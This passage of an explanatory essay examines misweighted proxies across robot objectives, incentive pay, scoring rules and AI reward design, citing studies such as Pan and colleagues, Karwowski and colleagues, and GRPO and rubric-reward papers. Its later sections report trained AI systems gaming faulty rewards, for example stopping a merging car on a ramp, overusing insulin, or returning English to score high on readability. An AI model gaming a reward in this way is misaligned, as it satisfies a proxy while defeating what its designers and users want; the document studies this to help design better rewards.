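One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing the omitted features. If y has to stay at 8, maximising x leads to (2, 8), where the true utility is 13.7. This can't do harm, but it rules out exchanging y for x, which would raise the true utility to 14.

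The other is to let the person keep changing the proxy. A hostile robot could ruin an omitted feature for a negligible gain in the proxy, and the best response would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted features only as much as it must to raise the named ones. The person then names the features with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility added per unit of budget. At (1, 8), x adds 2 and y adds 1, so the person names x. The two sensitivities are equal when x reaches 4, and the person stops the robot there, at the best point.

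With more features, the person can combine the remedies by naming only the most and least sensitive features at each stage, while the robot holds the rest fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best attainable state, assuming that true utility has no increasing returns and marginal costs never fall.

Neth objects that the person would have to measure every feature, including those left out because nobody could measure them, and know how much each contributes to true utility. Neth adds that someone who can measure everything has no clear reason to use a proxy.

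That last point doesn't account for the person in Neth's own example, who knows x and y but not α and β. This person can use a version of the second remedy. A feature's sensitivity is its current weight divided by its current cost, so the person can name one feature at a time just by judging which is currently worth more for its cost. A remedy designed for omitted features is therefore easier to apply when only the weights are wrong.

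Neth's preferred remedy is more modest. We maximise the best proxy we have, stop if things get worse, and look for a better one. The difficulty is noticing in time, because the harm may be delayed or have some other cause. This too is easier when the proxy includes everything. Someone who used 1.1x + y can compare (9, 1) with the earlier (4, 6) and see that the change was a bad one. Someone who recorded only x would see that it had risen from 4 to 9. (Neth also considers giving up on proxies and simply requiring preferences to be consistent, but rejects this because perfectly consistent preferences can still have terrible aims.)

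### New trade-off data or a new feature

Asking people which trade-offs they would accept can correct wrong weights. Suppose someone whose true utility is 3x + y chooses B, at (4, 2), over A, at (2, 5), so a unit of x is worth more than 1.5 units of y to them. If they then refuse to give up 4 units of y for one of x but agree to give up 2.75, their trade-off rate is between 2.75 and 4. These three answers rule out equal weights and come close to the true rate of 3. The simulations of noisy judgments in an earlier section showed that the answers needn't be perfect.

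No amount of such data can repair an omission if the missing feature stays off the list, but the data can reveal that something is missing. If two options are identical on every listed feature and someone firmly prefers one of them, no set of weights can explain the choice.

Data on past choices can also hide an omission. Suppose true utility is x + y + z, nobody has recorded z, and z has always been twice as large as x. The formula 3x + y then fits every past choice perfectly. But if someone maximises it by raising x without raising z, each extra unit of x adds only a third of the utility the formula predicts. Neth notes that correlations often disappear when people start to maximise a proxy. One reason, by Theorem 1, is that maximising the proxy drives z to its floor if z uses up part of the same budget.

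Finding a missing feature takes a different kind of question, and people are not good at answering it unaided. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down everything that would matter to them in choosing a business school, then to tick the relevant items on a list of 28 possible objectives. The 62 who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 on average, of which only 6.0 matched something they had written down.

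Ticking a box takes little thought, so some of the other 7.6 may not have mattered much. The students' own rankings are better evidence. On average, 1.4 of a student's five most important objectives came only from the list, and 71% of students had missed at least one of their top five. (The paper also reports that 4.0 of the top ten came only from the list, but this is less surprising. With 6.0 objectives of their own to fill ten places, students had to take about four from elsewhere.)

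A checklist is therefore an easy way to find omissions, at least in decisions that other people have faced before. Each feature it adds still needs a weight, and a badly guessed weight can do more harm than leaving the feature out. In the budget example with a floor of zero, someone who maximises x gets a true utility of 12.65. Maximising √x + y instead includes the missing feature but lowers the true utility to 11.75.

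## Paying people by a wrongly weighted measure

Paying people according to a proxy can affect both how much they work and how they divide their effort among tasks. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), gives the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill whatever the tests covered.

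### What a misweighted bonus costs

*Formal Measures in Informal Management* (Gibbons and Kaplan, 2015) describes a simple model of this problem, credited to Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994). An employee chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the employer values the tasks by the true weights f. No court or auditor could verify that value, so pay has to depend instead on a measure that gives the tasks weights g. The employee gets a fixed salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of measured performance.

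Suppose that putting *a* units of effort into a task costs the employee *a*²/2, that the tasks don't affect each other, and that nobody minds risk. We write f·g for the sum of the products of matching weights in f and g, and |g|² for the sum of the squares of the weights in g.

1. One more unit of effort on task i earns the employee b × gᵢ and costs aᵢ, so the employee stops at aᵢ = b × gᵢ. Effort is therefore proportional to the weights in the measure, whatever the employer values.
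2. The surplus, which is the employer's gain minus the cost of the effort, is b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2. The salary can divide it between the two sides in any way, so both want it to be as large as possible.
3. The best bonus rate is b = f·g/|g|², which gives a surplus of (f·g)²/(2|g|²).
4. A measure with the true weights would give |f|²/2. The misweighted measure therefore delivers a share cos²θ of the maximum, where θ is the angle between f and g.

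Budde (2006) derives the same share in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*. If the measure is an unweighted sum, the share is 1/(1 + CV²). The table shows the model's results for true weights of 3 and 1.

| Measure | Best bonus rate | Effort on each task | Value to employer | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights (3, 1) | 1 | 3 and 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
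| Equal weights (1, 1) | 2 | 2 and 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| First task only (1, 0) | 3 | 3 and 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Equal weights produce 80% of the maximum surplus. They would produce 60% if the true weights were 10 and 1, and 10% if only one of ten tasks mattered.

The 20% loss is almost double the 10.6% loss that equal weights caused on the quarter-circle frontier, where the true weights were the same. The loss here has two sources instead of one. The employee divides effort badly, so each unit produces less, and the employer therefore buys less effort.

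In this example, paying only for the first task works better than paying equally for both, because (1, 0) is at a smaller angle to the true weights than (1, 1) is. This assumes that the tasks don't affect each other, so the employee ignores the second task because it earns nothing, not because the first takes up the time.

### Why a worse measure calls for a smaller bonus

With equal weights and a bonus rate of 2, the employee puts 2 units of effort into each task. Another unit on either task would cost the employee about 2, but it would be worth 3 to the employer on the first task and only 1 on the second. The employee therefore puts too little effort into the first task and too much into the second. A higher bonus would increase effort on both tasks by the same amount, and the resulting loss on the second would outweigh the gain on the first.

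Gibbons and Kaplan write the best bonus rate as (|f|/|g|) × cos θ. The rate of 2 in the table is higher than the correct measure's rate of 1 only because (1, 1) is shorter than (3, 1). If we rescale (1, 1) to the length of (3, 1), the best rate is 0.89, and it falls towards zero as the angle approaches 90°. Holmstrom and Milgrom credit George Baker with the related result that an employer weakens incentives when an accounting system puts the wrong weights on profit contributions.

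An employer who ignores this advice can do worse than by paying no bonus. Suppose only one of ten tasks matters, the measure counts all ten equally, and the employer sets the bonus so that the total cost of effort is what a correct measure would have justified. The surplus is then −37% of the best possible surplus. With the right bonus rate for this measure, it would have been 10%.

An employer who pays by an unweighted sum can set the best rate by knowing only the average of the true weights, even without knowing which task matters more. That rate, f·g/|g|², equals the average, which is 2 for weights of 3 and 1. If the employer has the same beliefs about each task's weight, no other linear bonus scheme gives a higher expected surplus.

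### Tasks that compete for time

Most employees have limited time and energy, so more effort on one task makes another harder. Suppose each unit of effort on one task raises the cost of an extra unit on the other by a quarter. If the true weights are 3 and 1, paying by equal weights then yields 71% of the best surplus instead of 80%. The share falls because effort on the less valuable task now also discourages effort on the more valuable one.

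Tasks can also help each other. In Budde's example, the employer values only the first of two tasks, but the measure counts both equally. If the tasks are independent, this measure delivers half of the best surplus. If work on each makes the other easier, it delivers three quarters, because even a correctly paid employee would do some of both. Budde concludes that an employer should judge a measure by the efforts it produces and not by how closely its weights match the employer's own. (The paper also describes the three quarters as the squared cosine of the angle between the actual and ideal efforts, but in the example that figure is nine tenths.)

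Holmstrom and Milgrom focus on the case where an hour on either task is equally tiring. An employee who earns more per hour on one task will then spend all the time on it, so an employer who wants both done has to pay the same hourly rate for both. This is a reason for equal weights even when the tasks are unequally important. Suppose an employee has ten hours, and the employer's gain is 6√x + 2√y, where x and y are the hours on each task. The best division is nine hours on the first task and one on the second, for a gain of 20. If the employer pays three times as much per hour for the first task because it matters three times as much, the employee spends all ten hours on it and the gain falls to 19.0. With equal pay, the employee doesn't mind how the hours are divided and, by assumption, follows the employer's instructions. An employee who ignored them and spent five hours on each task would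 produce a gain of only 17.9.

If nobody can measure the second task, its hourly bonus is zero, and the employer can get both tasks done only by setting the other bonus to zero too. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to observe. A builder with such a bonus would have a reason to neglect courtesy and attention to detail. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, a fixed fee is best even when the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, and someone who would do nothing for a fixed fee needs another incentive.

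Fast-food chains offer some evidence for the theory. According to the studies that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, franchisees of firms such as McDonald's and Burger King paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The restaurants were otherwise very similar. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, so a strong reward for current sales is less likely to make them neglect it, whereas a salaried manager with the same reward would have little reason to protect it. Other differences between owners and managers could also contribute to the pattern.

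An employer can also divide the tasks differently or choose a different person to do them. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best to give the easily measured tasks to one employee, with strong bonuses, and the rest to another. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned agents*, argues that firms should hire managers who personally care about whatever the firm measures badly. In the example with independent tasks, an employee who is paid a bonus of 1 for each unit of effort on either task, and who also gets a personal satisfaction of 2 from each unit of the first, will choose efforts of 3 and 1. A neutral employee would choose the same efforts if paid by a correct measure. Chaigneau uses the argument to explain why firms with environmental and social commitments often hire chief executives who share those commitments but tie little of their pay to meeting them.

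### When pay also depends on luck

Measured performance usually includes some luck, and employees who dislike risk need higher average pay to accept a bonus that depends on it. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, therefore describes a performance measure by two properties, how much it distorts effort and how much risk it imposes. In Budde's version of the model with independent tasks, the share of the best surplus is

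cos²θ × 1/(1 + rσ²/|g|²),

where r is the employee's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance due to luck. A measure with the correct weights (3, 1) loses 20% of the surplus to risk when rσ² is 2.5. If rσ² is any higher, an employer would do better with an unweighted sum that involved no luck.

Risk can make equal bonus rates the best ones. If the employer measures each task separately and the effort cost is the same as before, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for independent tasks gives the best bonus rate for each task as its true weight divided by 1 + rσᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance due to luck on that task. Suppose the true weights are 3 and 1, rσ² is 2 for the first task, and the second involves no luck. The best bonus rates are then 3/3 and 1/1, so both are 1. An employer who knows the true weights exactly may therefore still do best to pay by different ones.

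### Which efforts a scoring rule can induce

People can also raise a score without doing any of the work it is supposed to reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to statewide tests to improve her performance rating. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan ask when a scoring rule can prevent such responses. In their model, people divide a limited amount of effort among activities, each of which raises one or more features. The evaluator sees only the features.

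Suppose a student's grade depends on test and homework points, and the student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework.

| One hour of | Test points | Homework points | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Cheating | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Copying | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The student studies if the weights are equal, but cheats if they are 3 and 1. Studying is the best use of time only if neither weight is more than twice the other. So even a teacher who is right that the test material matters three times as much as the homework material should not weight the grades 3 to 1, because that would reward cheating.

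Some weights make studying the best choice here because cheating and copying take longer to earn the same points. Matching one hour of study takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. If an hour of study added only one point to each feature, the student could match it with 20 minutes of each and use the remaining 20 minutes to gain more. Every scoring rule that rewards higher features, however complicated, would then favor cheating and copying over studying.

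Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that rewards higher feature values can get students to do an activity, some weighted sum can too. When no weights work, a more complicated rule of this kind won't either, so the teacher has to change the features or make them harder to fake, for example by supervising the test.

### How firms weight their measures

Matějka and Ray (2014), in *Balancing Incentive Weights and Difficulty of Performance Targets*, surveyed senior managers, mostly chief financial officers, about their annual bonus plans. The sample covered 1,217 companies and business units in 2011 and 2013, and left out plans that were entirely subjective. On average, the bonus for meeting every target depended on these things:

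| What the bonus depended on | Share of bonus |
|---|---|
| The unit's own financial targets | 65% |
| Subjective evaluation | 16% |
| Nonfinancial targets | 14% |
| Financial targets at a higher level of the firm | 3% |
| Other factors | 2% |

Many firms didn't have to weight targets, because 55% of the plans had only one. Another 26% had two, and 19% had three or more. The heavy weight on financial results may not be a mistake, because the survey couldn't measure how much each kind of performance was worth to a firm.

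The weights in a plan are also a poor guide to its incentives, because two targets with equal weights can have quite different effects on effort. A manager who is almost certain to hit or miss a target gains little by working harder on it, whatever its share of the bonus. Matějka and Ray therefore argue that effort depends on the difficulty of the targets as well as on their weights. Managers in the survey put the chance of meeting financial targets at 69% on average, compared with 75% for operational targets and 79% for teamwork targets.

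Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) studied a bonus plan at Global Financial Services, an international retail bank. The plan used a balanced scorecard, which combines financial measures with others such as customer satisfaction, and let supervisors choose the weights. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, supervisors gave the most weight to financial measures. Among the nonfinancial measures, they didn't give more weight to the better predictors of financial results. They also ignored some measures, considered things that weren't on the scorecard and changed the criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favoritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

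An employer who wants a scorecard's measures to count equally has to specify equal weights. Rich (2007), in *Interpreting the balanced scorecard*, found that managers who received a scorecard without weights applied their own and were unlikely to use every measure. Their decisions did not always reflect the factors they had called important at the start.

Gibbons and Kaplan are more optimistic about discretion. A supervisor who learns during the year that a measure has become misleading can give it less weight, which a fixed formula could not do. In their model this works when the employee sees the same information, even if a court could not verify it. They also suggest that managers should develop the scorecard themselves, because arguing about what to measure helps them agree on how to use it. They think such a scorecard may work better than an apparently perfect one from outside, but they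 call this part of their argument speculative, and their main evidence is a chief executive's experience at Mobil.

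## Wrongly weighted rewards in trained AI systems

If a reward function weights something too heavily, a program trained on it will do too much of that thing, as an employee might under a badly designed bonus. This is easy to study in simulations, where researchers can write down both the true reward and a faulty one, train a program on the faulty one, and see what happens to the true reward.

### Nine faulty rewards

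Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiment of this kind, using four simulated tasks: driving a few cars among human-like drivers, setting social distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each of nine faulty rewards, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and checked whether the larger networks earned less true reward.

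| Task | Faulty reward | Class | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
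| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces total cost | Ontological | Yes |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |

The true reward fell in one of the four misweighting cases, three of the four ontological cases, and the only scope case. Misweighting looks like the mildest of the three errors, but nine cases are too few to establish that. Even if the type of error made no difference, misweighting would account for at most one of the five falls by chance one time in six.

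Like the epidemic proxy that omits political cost, the insulin proxy is really a subset proxy. It includes the patient's health risk but not the price of insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall.

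The entry for jerky movement in Riverraid is also doubtful. The paper's table marks this misweighting as harmless, but its text reports that longer training under the same kind of proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. If that counts as a fall, the true reward fell in two of the four misweighting cases. Later in the study, one of the researchers labelled trained programs as acceptable or problematic. Most were problematic in both traffic misweighting tasks (7 of 10 and 9 of 12), although the table marks only one of these tasks as harmful. But those labels compare programs with one another, so they don't show that the true reward fell as networks grew.

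The paper also doesn't measure how wrong each proxy was on a common scale. A slightly wrong weight may do less harm than a badly chosen substitute for commuting time, but that would be little evidence about the two classes in general.

The experiment shows that wrong weights alone can make a larger network perform worse, and that the change can be abrupt, so a designer who tests only small networks may get no warning. For example, when the reward used average speed instead of commuting time, small networks slowed the highway traffic slightly to let a car merge. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway never had to slow down.

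Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards in three of the four settings they checked, but the true reward still fell in some of those three. Reward hacking was most severe in the setting with a negative correlation, and there was none for pairs of rewards that were very highly correlated.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues tested random rewards instead of hand-built ones. They generated small environments such as grids and trees, drew a random true reward for each, and made ten proxies by blending it with another random reward in different proportions. All ten proxies put the wrong weights on visit counts.

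The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The proxies ranged from nearly right to almost unrelated to the true reward, and a different mixture would have given a different percentage, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the same thing would happen with rewards that people write.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall of the true reward geometrically. Training at first moves the visit counts in the direction of the proxy's weights, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy's weights and the true weights is below 90°. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, such as an action that it already takes every time. Training can then continue only along that limit, in a direction further from the proxy's weights. If this new direction is more than 90° from the true weights, the true reward falls.

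Let θ be the largest angle that might separate the proxy's weights from the true weights, and let φ be the angle between the next training step and the proxy's weights. The angle between that step and the true weights could be as large as φ + θ. Training should therefore stop once φ exceeds 90° − θ, because the next step could then be more than 90° from the true weights and lower the true reward.

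In the running example, the proxy is x + y and the true utility is 3x + y. The angle θ is 26.6°, so the rule allows only steps within 63.4° of the proxy's weights. It correctly forbids the move from B at (4, 2) to A at (2, 5), which is at 78.7° and would lower true utility by 3. It also forbids the move from B to (7, 0), which is at the same angle but would raise true utility by 7.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. The rule also requires an estimate of θ, and the guarantee fails if that estimate is too low. The rule is therefore most useful when a fall would be much worse than a missed improvement.

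### Driving rewards and inverse reward design

Designers who set reward weights by hand may not notice the trade-offs those weights imply. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) examines published rewards for training self-driving programs. One of its checks compares a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash and a car that stays parked.

Suppose a reward gives 100 points for completing a 10 km trip, −900 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. Driving then scores higher on average than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten, or less than about once every 100 km. A penalty of 900 may have looked severe to the designer, but the reward still favors driving at crash rates that few passengers would accept.

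The published rewards did badly on this check. Even the most cautious one scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers do. A designer can find such errors without training anything, by checking whether the weights correctly rank a few outcomes whose order is obvious.

Badly chosen weights may still contain information about what the designer wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that a designer picks weights that lead to good behaviour in the situations the designer has in mind. The better that behaviour scores under a possible set of true weights, the more likely that set is to be correct. In new situations, the AI system plans cautiously, allowing for all the sets of weights that remain likely.

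In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt. The designer doesn't think about lava, but the robot later encounters it. Because the designer's environment had no lava, the stated weights are no evidence of how bad it is, so a cautious robot goes around it.

Suppose a designer tested the unweighted sum x + y on three options, (3, 3), (2, 1) and (1, 2), and was satisfied because it ranked (3, 3) highest. That option ranks highest under any positive weights, so the test provides no evidence that x and y matter equally.

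Suppose the program has to choose among A at (2, 5), B at (4, 2) and C at (3, 3). If it takes the proxy literally, it chooses A. If true utility could be either 3x + y or x + 3y, A might be worth only 11, while C is worth 12 in both cases, so a program that guards against the worst case chooses C. But if the two functions are equally likely, A is worth 14 on average, so choosing C lowers expected utility by 2. Treating the weights as evidence shows what is uncertain, but the designer still has to decide how cautious the program should be.

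### Adding up a language model's rewards

Developers often train language models on several rewards at once. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach as simply adding them up.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a prominent example of an AI system trained on an unweighted sum of rewards. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that for mathematics and coding they combined a reward for accuracy and one for correct format "with the same weight". The model tended to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning, so they also added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, again without a separate weight. The language reward slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

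If a correct answer earns one point, raising the share of target-language words from half to all of them is worth half a correct answer. The formula implies this rate whether or not it reflects what users want. (DeepSeek also used a reward that a model had learned from preferences, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on it could lead to reward hacking. This is a simple form of early stopping.)

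How much each reward affects training depends on how much it varies between answers, as well as on its weight in the formula. DeepSeek used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. A reward that is the same for every answer in the group has no effect, however large its weight.

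Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when rewards are added together, those that vary more have more influence. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the training signal equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of .20 and .98 with the signal, so the first has very little influence on training even though both have a weight of one.

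They tested this by training three small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. For the Llama-based model, average readability rose from .67 to .90 while accuracy fell from .65 to .60. In one example, the model returned simple English instead of Japanese, and the readability formula scored it at .99.

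When another language model judged overall quality, it chose this model's translations over the untrained version's only 36% of the time. It chose the other two models' translations over those of their untrained versions 53% and 66% of the time, so unequal variation did not always lower quality.

To fix this, Ichihara and colleagues standardise each reward within the group before adding. All three models then won between 69% and 89% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues made a similar change when training models to use software tools, where the reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the reward for format was 0 or 1. For their smallest model, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

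Standardising within groups worked better than adding raw rewards in these tests, but it also implies trade-off rates that nobody chose and that change from one prompt to the next. Suppose 8 of 16 answers to a prompt are correct and 15 have the right format. The standard deviations are .50 for correctness and .24 for format, so after standardising, correctness is worth 2 units and the right format is worth 4.1. A wrong answer in the right format now scores higher than a correct answer in the wrong format, although they would tie in the plain sum. If only 8 answers had the right format, the two would also tie after standardising.

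### When changing a weight has little effect

A designer who dislikes the result can change the weights, but this may have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Staying within the limit was much easier than answering correctly. With both GRPO and their own method, the model earned nearly full marks for length within about 100 training steps, and correctness fell at first.

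They then tried to give correctness priority by lowering the weight on length. Cutting it from 1 to .75 or .5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard mathematics test by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of .25 made a clear difference.

GRPO cancels the weight on length, whatever its size, when all the answers to a prompt are wrong. The total rewards then differ only because of length, and dividing by their standard deviation removes the weight.

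Giving the length point only to correct answers worked better. With Liu and colleagues' method, accuracy on the same test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, lowering the weight on length had a steady effect. This reward is no longer a weighted sum, because the value of a short answer depends on whether it is correct. No choice of weights in a plain sum would have expressed the same priority, so the original problem was partly the form of the reward.

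### Rubrics and their weights

For tasks without a single correct answer, such as giving medical advice, developers often use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. Another language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the results. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) includes a weight for each criterion in this sum, and Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Criteria Matter* that the weights are commonly equal.

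*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a score is a sum, an answer that fails a critical criterion can make up the loss by meeting easier ones. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of France, where a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than a correct answer without them. This is the same problem as the cleaning robot's, because correctness matters more than the other two criteria combined.

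Setting weights by hand, the obvious remedy, has not clearly helped. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric for each prompt and label the criteria by importance. When they added up the criteria explicitly, they gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. In one training experiment, the trained model scored 38.8% on 1,000 medical conversations without the importance labels and 37.2% with them.

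One possible reason is that the weights are fairly similar, with a coefficient of variation of only about 0.36 across the criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' medical data. If the criteria are independent and equally hard to meet, a sum with these weights correlates .94 with an unweighted one, so the weights could have improved the ranking only slightly, even if they were perfectly chosen. Dropping all but the essential criteria did more harm, lowering the score to 34.9%.

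Learned weights have done better than equal weights when the aim is to match human preferences. *EcomWriteBench* (2026) fitted weights to people's choices between pieces of e-commerce writing. On new examples, equal weights agreed with the human annotators 82.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for a single set of learned weights and 89.0% for separate learned weights for each task. Most of the gain came from letting the weights vary by task.

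Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, compared all three kinds of weights. They had two language models judge groups of answers and counted how many groups each sum ranked entirely correctly. The table gives their results for the raw judge scores and the results of the other two studies.

| Test | Equal weights | Hand-set weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
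| Medical conversations, score after training | 38.8% | 37.2% | – |
| Agreement with annotators on e-commerce writing | 82.6% | – | 89.0% |
| Groups ranked correctly, Mistral-7B as judge | 75.8% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| Groups ranked correctly, Qwen3.6-27B as judge | 81.6% | 80.8% | 81.4% |

Fan and colleagues also tried four other ways of processing the scores. Across all ten combinations of judge and method, the hand-set weights improved the ranking in four and worsened it in four. But their test favours equal weights, because it defines the correct ranking by how many criteria each answer meets, and weighting by importance can't improve on an exact count of those criteria. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether people value the criteria equally.

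Learned weights still helped slightly in nine of the ten combinations. They could help because each score reflects the judge's confidence that an answer meets a criterion, and the average gap in score between answers that meet it and answers that don't varies by criterion. A criterion with a gap of 30 counts three times as much in the sum as one with a gap of 10, even if both have a weight of one.

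Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gap can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this using the correct labels, the share of groups that Mistral-7B ranked correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on their training data. Dividing by a small gap also magnifies the random error in that criterion's scores. A reward may work better if it gives less weight to criteria that the judge can't assess well, just as an employer may do best to pay less for a task that is measured noisily.

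Limiting extreme scores worked better than equalising the gaps, raising the share of correct rankings to 77.2%. Fan and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B three times with the raw sum as the reward and three times with the limited scores. All the criteria had equal weights in both rewards, but the model's score on a writing test rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the raw sum and to 52.2 with the limited scores.

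Other recent methods also weight each criterion partly by what it reveals about an answer. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model from educational testing to infer an answer's overall quality from the judge's verdicts. This raised scores by 1.7 points compared with training on the sum of assigned points. *MatrixReward* (2026) derives weights from how much answers differ on each criterion and how the criteria correlate. Models trained this way averaged 63.0 on four tests, compared with 60.2 for models trained with importance weights set in advance.

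These methods can correct for noisy or overlapping criteria, but they can't detect that people care a great deal about a criterion on which the answers rarely differ. Yang and colleagues instead have a language model judge which criterion in each pair matters more for the prompt, then turn these judgments into weights. They report that these weights consistently matched human preferences better than equal weights did on six tests. As with the ranking formulas for human decisions, the model only has to judge which criterion matters more, not by how much.
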